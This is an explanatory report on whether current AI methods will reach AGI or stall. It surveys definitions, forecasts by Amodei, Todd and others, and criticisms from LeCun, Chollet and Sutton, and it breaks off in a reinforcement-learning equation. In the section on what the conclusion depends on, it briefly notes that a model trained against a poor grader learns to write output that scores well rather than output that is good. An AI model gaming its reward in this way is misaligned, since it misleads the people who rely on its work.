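# Will AI progress stall short of AGI? The evidence, the forecasts and what they mean for chip controls

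## What AGI, a stall and current architectures mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at or above human level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors are trying to build it, mainly with large language models. These are neural networks that learn from vast quantities of text and other data, and people use them to answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs on a computer. Some researchers expect improved and scaled-up versions of these systems to become AGI. Others expect progress to level off until someone finds a missing idea. Which group is right affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive and the case for policies whose value depends on that timing, such as the US export controls that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

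In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to different definitions of the term. They add that people with similar training who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it.

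### How developers build a present system

Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that relates each part of its input to the other parts. In pretraining, developers feed the network text in small pieces, called tokens, and train it to predict the next one. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. The pretrained network only continues text, so developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check,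 such as whether a program passes its tests.

A trained model can also use extra computation while it answers. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers, trying approaches, checking them and dropping those that fail. Ordinary software called scaffolding connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, returns the results and starts the next step. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so information found in one session is available in later ones only if the scaffolding has saved it in a file.

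All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for the simplest designs puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Once trained, it needs roughly two FLOP per parameter to produce one token, or 2 × 10¹¹. That is far less than training takes, but a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens per question, for millions of users. Sarma and colleagues also use "compute" for the hardware, which chip controls restrict in order to limit the calculation.

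A time horizon measures how long a task a model can manage, with length counted in the working time of a skilled human and not in the model's own running time. Evaluators time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success against length. A simple form of that curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a five-hour horizon at even odds would have one of 75 minutes at 80%. With $\beta = 0.5$ the same model's 80% horizon would be under 20 minutes. Five hours is close to what METR, a research organisation that specialises in these measurements, estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025.

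A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If success rates fall as tasks get longer, the models of mid-2024 already had a 50% time horizon above 90 minutes on this kind of work.

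### Rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" rules out a tool that needs steering at every step. "Most" is less clear, because the charter does not specify which work counts or how to add it up. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's recent statement of principles, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

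Survey researchers have used stricter definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Under its definitions, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor arrives when machines could outperform human workers at lower cost in every occupation. Both definitions include physical work. For both, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and to leave aside jobs such as jury service, in which being human matters in itself.

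The two conditions look almost identical, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Yet the date by which respondents gave full automation a 50% chance was about 70 years later than the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and cannot explain it. They note that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the automation question followed others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. A headline about when "experts expect AGI" therefore means little unless you know what the experts were asked. Definitions of HLMI also differ between surveys. An older one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much weaker requirement than doing every task at lower cost.

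Metaculus, a website where users forecast events, needs checkable conditions. Its lower bar, known as the "weakly general" question, comes from *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize (convincing judges in conversation that it is human). It must score 90% on a test of common-sense pronoun resolution, reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. It must also be unified enough to explain its own exam answers, which excludes a bundle of specialist programs.

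The site's "first general AI" question has stricter criteria. In Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, they include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine. They also include the robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and 90% average accuracy on a broad set of exam questions. A mirror of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, adds 90% on interview-level programming problems. A two-hour Turing test gives a machine much more time to make a revealing mistake than a five-minute one. In five-minute versions, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*.

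*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychology instead. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system must score the full hundred to count as AGI.

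| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage because their parameters are fixed, so neither could stably take in new information from experience. In AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, names continual learning and visual processing as the largest remaining obstacles and considers them tractable. The project's website still led with the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores in August 2026, after developers had released several newer generations of models, so GPT-5's 57% describes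 AI in 2025. The score also doesn't measure how much work remains before AGI. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, while the last ten points might take longer than the previous thirty.

Suppose a company builds a system that does every job a person can do at a screen, better and more cheaply than people do, and that such jobs make up 60% of paid work by value. The system cannot control a robot. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it relies on written notes to retain new information.

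| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | It outperforms people at most paid work |
| HLMI | No | It cannot wire a house |
| Full automation of labor | No | Surgeons and truck drivers keep their jobs |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Probably | The doubt is whether notes suffice to learn the video game |
| Metaculus, "first general AI" | No | It cannot assemble the model car |
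| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It scores at most 90%, for want of memory storage |

Hendrycks and colleagues intend what the last row shows. They test for the underlying abilities because a system can often work around a missing one. From an employer's point of view, their definition can also err in the other direction. A system could score 100% and still fall short of OpenAI's bar, because a well-educated adult is not a patent lawyer, a tax accountant and a chip designer all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they define human-level AI and leave economic value to other work.

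Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects. It means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, which forecasters often translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. These gaps can be long. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. Transformative AI could also come before AGI, if a system that was very bad at half of human work were good enough at scientific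 research.

### Stopping now, levelling off, far away

People conflate several doubts about language models, some stronger than others. "Progress is stopping now" is a claim about the present. "The current recipe will level off below AGI", which this report calls insufficiency, is a claim about what one method can reach at any feasible scale. "AGI is far away" is a claim about a date. A stall, as distinct from all three, is a lasting flattening of capability below AGI even though developers keep investing. Insufficiency produces a stall only if nobody finds a way past the limit for a long time.

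Current architectures could be insufficient for AGI even if progress isn't stalling now and AGI isn't far away. Suppose models keep improving until 2029 and then level off, because no amount of further training teaches them to learn on the job. In 2030 a university group publishes a method that does, companies add it to their existing models, and AGI arrives in 2032. Insufficiency is true in this case, since the 2026 recipe would have failed at any scale, but in 2026 progress was not stopping and AGI was six years away. It could also be that the recipe works but AGI is far away because the necessary chips and power stations take 25 years to build.

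Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. The claim that progress is stopping now can be tested against recent measurements. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement of November 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, and puts AI agent effort in OpenAI's research organisation at 5.7 workdays for every human workday. These figures measure use, which can keep rising for a while after ability has flattened, and the Anthropic figure is the company's own. They still fit poorly with the claim that progress is stopping now. They don't refute insufficiency, because progress can continue for years and flatten later.

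In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that scaling alone cannot produce AGI and that AGI is therefore further off than supporters of scaling think. Bakshi is a lawyer in New Delhi, cited here as an example of this argument more than as an authority. He accepts that scaling has produced striking results and does not dispute the measured relationships behind it. But he holds that general intelligence has 23 separate requirements, from connecting symbols to the world to operating within institutions, and that progress on one does not carry over to the rest. His conclusion about distance depends on the number of requirements and their independence. Someone who believed that a single piece was missing could agree that scaling is not enough and still expect AGI soon. Bakshi himself allows that architectures already under development may meet some of the 23 requirements.

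### Why the "current architecture" keeps moving

In 2022, critics of the current approach were judging models that were pretrained on text, perhaps tuned on human ratings, and answered immediately. Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, reached the public only in 2024. In the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 got zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 got seven. A critic who had said that the 2022 approach could not reason through new problems can claim to have been right, because developers had to add something. A supporter can answer that the addition ran on the same transformers and took about two years. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether reasoning training counts as a new idea.

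Both sides define current architectures loosely. Bakshi describes the systems he criticises as trained to predict the next token, which leaves out the reinforcement learning that now follows. He describes the opposing view, the scaling hypothesis, as the belief that more parameters, data and computing will approach general intelligence "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements", and almost any future discovery could be called a refinement. Current methods have also begun to use the AI systems they produced. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI systems now write most of the research code at the leading companies, generate and filter pretraining data, and supply the reward signal in later training.

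As of late 2026, "current architectures" means large neural networks, mostly transformers, that developers pretrain on text and other data, train further by reinforcement learning, and run with reasoning steps and tools. Their parameters stay fixed during use, and this is the feature most likely to change next. If a company releases a model that keeps learning while people use it, both those who called current architectures sufficient for AGI and those who called them insufficient will claim to have been right, unless they have said beforehand whether such a model counts as a current architecture.

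## The case that present methods will reach AGI

People who expect present methods to reach AGI disagree about how much invention is still to come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, which suggested that the inventing was over. Benjamin Todd quotes him and then makes a more careful case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he published for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Todd thinks that extending existing trends by one to five years could be enough for AGI, but he also expects researchers to add at least one major new technique by 2030.

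Few people argue that scaling alone, with no new ideas, will reach AGI. Those whom Sarma and colleagues call "scaling maximalists" come closest. They expect small algorithmic improvements and help from AI in doing research, but think extra compute matters far more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, partly shares their view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance one or two big ideas are still missing.

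Some researchers who argue against scaling also belong in this camp, because developers can build the systems they propose from present models and scaffolding. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, argues that enlarging a single model will not produce AGI but that systems of cooperating agents will. Liao and colleagues reason that if one model must learn a problem with $D$ dimensions from $N$ examples, its error shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/D}$. If a router instead splits the problem among $K$ specialists, each facing at most $d$ dimensions, the error is about $K N^{-1/d}$. With a trillion examples and $D = 12$, the single model's error is 0.1, while ten specialists with $d = 4$ bring it down to 0.01. They assume that the router makes almost no mistakes and that the single model starts with no knowledge of how the problem divides. Real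 language models learn much of this structure in training, so the practical advantage is probably smaller.

### Capability has risen with compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bases his forecasts largely on AI's progress so far. In January 2026 he argued that if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

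Amodei hedges his dates, though headlines tend to drop the hedges. According to Sarma and colleagues, his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be one or two years away but "could also be considerably further out". By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was describing AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", which falls short of saying that powerful AI has arrived.

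Todd's article for 80,000 Hours extrapolates from the record by multiplying growth in training compute by gains in efficiency to get "effective compute". A method that needs a third as much calculation for the same result triples effective compute. If the trends hold until about 2028, developers will be able to train a model that exceeds GPT-4 in effective compute by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. Another improvement of that size might plausibly get most of the way to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same kind of extrapolation in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, before the public had seen a reasoning model, and judged AGI plausible by 2027.

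However, multiplying compute by the same factor each time need not produce the same gain in usefulness. According to Sarma and colleagues, supporters see no principled reason why scaling should fail at any particular size. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in R&D World, answers that scaling laws are observations like Moore's law, the decades-long trend in chip density, and that Moore's law ran out. Both points can be true, because not knowing where a trend will break isn't a reason to think it will continue.

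### Several sources of improvement

Todd counts four "drivers" of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering, also called inference scaling) and agent scaffolding. Progress can therefore continue even if one driver weakens. His main example is 2024, when many people thought AI had stalled because larger pretraining runs seemed to be producing smaller gains. That year OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn its model GPT-4o into o1, which answered a set of specialist science questions about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant fields. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on those questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that all four drivers had kept working up to October.

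The drivers also reinforce one another. Developers can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that a checker confirms, and train the next model on them. They can also let a model think for a long time, train a successor to give the resulting answers almost immediately, and then let the successor think for even longer. DeepMind's AlphaZero used essentially this loop to become superhuman at Go within a couple of days, without learning from human games, although Go has the advantage that every game ends in a clear win or loss.

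Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a similar effect in 2026. According to R&D World, he said that better pretraining makes every later step easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error. He also said that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He meant how much of the distance OpenAI had covered, though people sometimes misread the figure as a probability. No agreed measure of that distance exists, so the figure mainly shows how confident he is. Within a couple of years, he expected an AI that could do almost any intellectual task at a computer but would still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some things and weak at others. That is a much lower bar than HLMI.

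The four drivers could all slow at once because they run on the same supply of chips. If each had an independent 30% chance of fading by 2030, the chance of losing all four would be $0.3^4$, or less than 1%. But if there were also a 20% chance that a shortage of compute slowed them all, the chance of losing all four would be just over 20%, and adding a fifth driver would hardly change it. If better pretraining speeds up reinforcement learning, as Brockman says, weaker pretraining gains will slow it down. Reinforcement learning took a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and, by the account in 80,000 Hours, now takes more than half, so the compute used for it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

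Todd answers that when researchers notice a driver of progress running out, they look for another. By his count, they have found a new one every one or two years, and an advance as fundamental as the transformer about once a decade.

### Abilities that critics had ruled out

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he believed that no text explains this. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 got the answer right with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 got it easily. GPT-4 also solved the pronoun puzzles that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2012 as a test that a machine could not pass by simple tricks. Those puzzles are part of Metaculus's lower bar for AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its best internal model had solved more than 100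 open problems in mathematics.

Steady improvement can produce abilities that seem to appear suddenly. Booking a hotel might take an agent 20 steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes the job about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. Someone who tried the agent before this improvement would disagree with someone who tried it afterwards about whether AI can book hotels.

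This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who says language models will never do something, but it is weaker evidence that any particular remaining gap will close. Supporters tend to remember the predictions that failed, and some gaps have lasted, such as the lack of long-term memory storage in GPT-4 and GPT-5. Reasoning improved after developers found a way to train it on problems with checkable answers, and they may or may not find something comparable for learning on the job. LeCun could add that answering a question about a table is different from predicting what objects will do.

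### AI that helps to build its successors

If AI gets good enough at coding and research, it can help solve whatever problems remain before AGI. Amodei now stresses this premise most. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

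*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, extends the idea to AI that automates AI research and then improves very quickly. Sarma and colleagues consider it the most detailed public statement of the scaling maximalists' position. The scenario followed the path its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later than those in the scenario. 80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, now expects an automated coder around 2027 to 2030 and, one to three years later, AI that outdoes human experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

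The reasoning is that AI is best at coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, which have much in common with AI research. If a model could do month-long engineering tasks, millions of copies could generate thousands of ideas for better algorithms and test them in small experiments. Todd thinks the resulting feedback loop could produce three to five years of progress in less than one.

How much the loop speeds things up depends on the work AI can't yet do. Todd describes a software engineer who spends half her time coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, her output rises by a factor of $1/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 1.8, because the other half of her job takes as long as before. In AI research, the parts AI doesn't yet speed up include deciding what is worth trying and waiting for large experiments to finish.

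In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legislation that sets speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law could delay AGI, but it would not make present methods less capable of reaching it.

### What the conclusion depends on

The main evidence that present methods will reach AGI is the record of rising capability. It supports that conclusion only if the trend continues at amounts of compute that nobody has yet used, and if whatever AGI requires is among the things that improve. The second condition could fail if, for example, a model topped every benchmark with clear right answers but was still bad at deciding what a company should build.

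Todd thinks the strongest case against his own view concerns ill-defined tasks that take months and need a lot of context. These tasks offer no quick, checkable result, so developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach them. Examples are also missing from the training data, and such tasks make up a large part of most knowledge jobs. Todd replies in 80,000 Hours that AI is improving at messy work too, from a lower starting point. He adds that judging a strategy is easier than devising one, so AI graders could supply some of the missing training signal. This depends on the quality of the graders, because a model trained against a poor judge of business plans will learn to write plans that score well, whether or not they are good.

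New drivers of progress and AI systems that do research make a stall less likely, because they support the conclusion that the field will get past whatever limits it meets. They don't show that present methods are sufficient, and a supporter who is counting on a driver nobody has invented yet has more or less conceded that something is missing. Some critics doubt that AI could find the missing piece. In the strongest version that Sarma and colleagues describe of the claim that present methods are insufficient, present systems also lack the creativity to invent the architecture that would replace them.

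### Whether company leaders can be trusted on this

Many of the people making this case would profit if others believed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was ahead in the AI race, preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes an unresolved commercial tension in companies that warn about powerful AI while raising money to build it. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's worry is sincere. His main objection is to letting the industry regulate itself, and that objection doesn't depend on whether scaling works.

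The usual reply is that leaders and investors also lose money if they are wrong. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders are often the companies with the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other. A company may also invest because it fears a rival will get there first. And investors can profit greatly from AI that never becomes AGI, so their spending is better evidence that they expect valuable products than that they expect present methods to reach AGI.

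Amodei's call to slow down looks like a sacrifice, and he says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but a slower race could also benefit whichever company is ahead. Anthropic's purchases do not establish how confident he is that AGI is near. *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with him on the Dwarkesh Podcast, discussed whether Anthropic was buying too little compute for a company with such short timelines. He could sincerely believe those timelines and still buy cautiously, because a firm that bought chips on the assumption that AGI would arrive in 2027 could go bankrupt if it arrived in 2029.

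A leader's financial interest is a good reason to discount his unsupported claims, especially about dates. It matters much less for claims that outsiders can measure, such as whether models are succeeding at longer tasks. Todd doesn't sell AI models and reaches a similar view, though his organisation encourages people to work on AI risk, so it also has a stake in the answer.

### What would count against it

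Brockman's prediction is the easiest to check. If AI still can't do almost any intellectual task at a computer by about 2028, he was wrong, although the word "jagged" allows for some gaps in ability. Amodei gave no date for his hedge that powerful AI could be considerably further out.

Sarma and colleagues would look at training runs costing $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so evaluators would need to check whether these models can handle unfamiliar problems, cause and effect, and long tasks of many steps. If the models stay brittle despite the extra compute, the case that present methods are insufficient gets stronger. But evaluators can't yet reliably tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples, so a supporter of those methods could dispute the result.

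Todd expects the years from 2028 to 2032 to be decisive. He very roughly gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower route that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a long plateau in which AI remains a tool for well-defined tasks. He says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. He expects growth in compute to slow after about 2028, so if AI progress slowed after that, it would be hard to tell whether the method had reached its limit or developers had run short of chips and electricity. Deliberate pauses of the kind Amodei wants would make it even harder to tell. The clearest sign that supporters are wrong would be a couple of years without improvement on long, messy tasks while developers were still rapidly increasing compute.

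## The case that language models lack something scale cannot supply

The best-known critics of language models expect them to keep improving for a while. But they argue that something in how developers build and train the models will keep them short of general intelligence at any amount of compute, though they disagree about what it is. Several of their arguments date from 2023 or earlier, before the public had seen a reasoning model, so even those that were right about older systems may not hold for today's.

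### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun's most quoted argument is a formula. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, called autoregressive language models "doomed". An autoregressive model produces one token at a time and treats everything it has already written as given. Suppose each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

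$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e = 0.001$, the chance of a correct answer is about 37% at $n = 1{,}000$ tokens and less than one in 20,000 at $n = 10{,}000$. According to the slides, the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is sound, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it rests on three assumptions: the chance of error is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun has acknowledged the second assumption. According to PPC Land, his slides for a New York University seminar state the formula with the condition that errors are independent. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether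 training might instead pull a model back towards the truth.

Dropping the third assumption changes the result most. Let $r$ be the chance, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track. If $p_n$ is the probability of being on track after $n$ tokens, then

$$p_{n+1} = (1-e)\,p_n + r\,(1-p_n)$$

With $r = 0$, this is LeCun's formula. With any positive $r$, the probability levels off at $r/(e+r)$. A model with $e = 0.001$ that corrects a mistake after 100 tokens on average has $r = 0.01$, so it is on track about 91% of the time, whether it has written a thousand tokens or a million.

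An outside checker helps even more. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token proof in ten blocks, and software rejects any block that contains an error. The model gets each block right on the first attempt about 90% of the time. If it can make up to three independent attempts at each block, it completes the whole proof more than 99% of the time. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with a checker and those without one. He presents this as a hypothesis to test on real systems.

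Recovery requires somebody or something to detect the mistake. A reasoning model can often detect an error in its algebra, but it is much less likely to detect an assumption in the third paragraph of a business plan that will fail in two years. On work like that, $r$ may be close to zero. The formula therefore gives a good reason to worry about long tasks with hidden mistakes, which are hard for people too, but it doesn't show that producing one token at a time prevents models from completing long tasks in general.

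LeCun prefers energy-based models, which give a complete answer a single score, so that no early token commits the system. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that turning these scores into probabilities requires summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible answers, whereas an autoregressive model only has to compare 100,000 options a thousand times. LeCun avoids the sum by giving up probabilities and searching for an answer with a good score.

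### World models and planning

LeCun's broader objection is that language models don't understand how the world works and can't plan. In 2023 he said they were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools, partly because they do a fixed amount of computation per token. That was a serious limit for a model that answered immediately. But a model that writes 20,000 tokens of working does 20,000 times the computation it does for one token, and each step can build on the last. Mathematics and tool use have since become strengths. Planning has improved too, although Transformer reports that leading models are often still unreliable on long, multi-step tasks.

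LeCun still maintains that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI because text is too limited a source of knowledge. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, gives his current calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

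Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment earlier, and people blind from birth still develop general intelligence. If the child and the model receive the same number of bytes, the amount of data can't explain the difference between them, so the argument depends on vision teaching things that text does not. Developers already train many models on images, sound and video as well as text, so LeCun's conclusion about text alone doesn't rule those models out. However, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he still said language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

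A system could also learn something about the world by predicting text. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. As Transformer describes, the model's internal activity came to represent the board, and the model used that representation to play. Other researchers trained transformers to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York City and found that the models' internal maps contained impossible routes. Prediction can produce a world model, but a system that predicts well may not have one.

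LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that generates video has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including how each leaf on a tree will move, which is both unpredictable and unimportant. A JEPA predicts a summary of what comes next. One part of the system, the encoder, turns the present $x$ into a representation $s_x$ and the future $y$ into a representation $s_y$. A predictor then estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$, the action taken $a$, and a variable $z$ that stands for whatever the present leaves open, such as which way a car will turn at a junction. Training reduces the prediction error

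$$D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, a, z)\big)$$

The system could give every scene the same representation, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. LeCun therefore adds terms that keep as much information as possible in $s_x$ and $s_y$, and as little as possible in $z$, which could otherwise contain the answer.

To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in its world model and picks the one whose predicted result best meets its objectives. LeCun wants it to plan at several levels. For a trip from his office in New York to Paris, the top level would choose to go to the airport, the next would choose to take a taxi, and the lowest would work out how to stand up and reach the street.

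The results so far are modest. A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, moved unfamiliar objects on command. In 2023, LeCun listed planning under uncertainty and planning with an inaccurate world model among the unsolved problems. He expected human-level AI to take "years to decades" but had no doubt that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain.

### Learning new skills efficiently

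The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that the field was wrong to measure skill, which can come from practice or from knowledge that a designer built in. As Bakshi summarises his view, the best measure of general intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience. Suppose one person plays a new card game well after five hands and another needs five thousand. They end up equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent, provided both began with the same knowledge of card games. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few examples of a hidden rule for transforming coloured grids and asks the solver to apply the rule to a new one.

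Driving shows how large the difference can be. The Transformer article's writer passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as much, and billions more in simulation. This comparison overstates the human's advantage, because the writer had already spent years learning to see and move.

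Inefficient learning is expensive, but it doesn't always limit what a system can learn. A system may need a million hours of practice to learn what a person learns in a hundred, but this matters little if developers can generate those hours cheaply. Generating practice this way has worked well in mathematics and programming. Chollet's objection is stronger for skills that nobody can practise a million times, such as running a hospital through the first weeks of an unfamiliar epidemic.

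Current systems can also learn some skills from a few examples within a single session, without any change to their parameters. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of ARC in December 2024, Chollet called it an important advance in adapting to new tasks, but said it was not AGI. Models have since made large gains on later versions of the test. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

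### Goals and experience

Supporters of scaling often quote Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. But in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models are themselves built on human knowledge, and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them.

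Sutton's main premise is that intelligence means achieving goals in the world. A language model learns to predict what a person would say. That prediction changes nothing in the world, and nothing that happens afterwards tells the model whether it was the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning of the kind Sutton helped to invent, an agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how well things will go from its present situation $s$. It acts, receives a reward $R$, finds itself in a new situation $s'$, and corrects the estimate:

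$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

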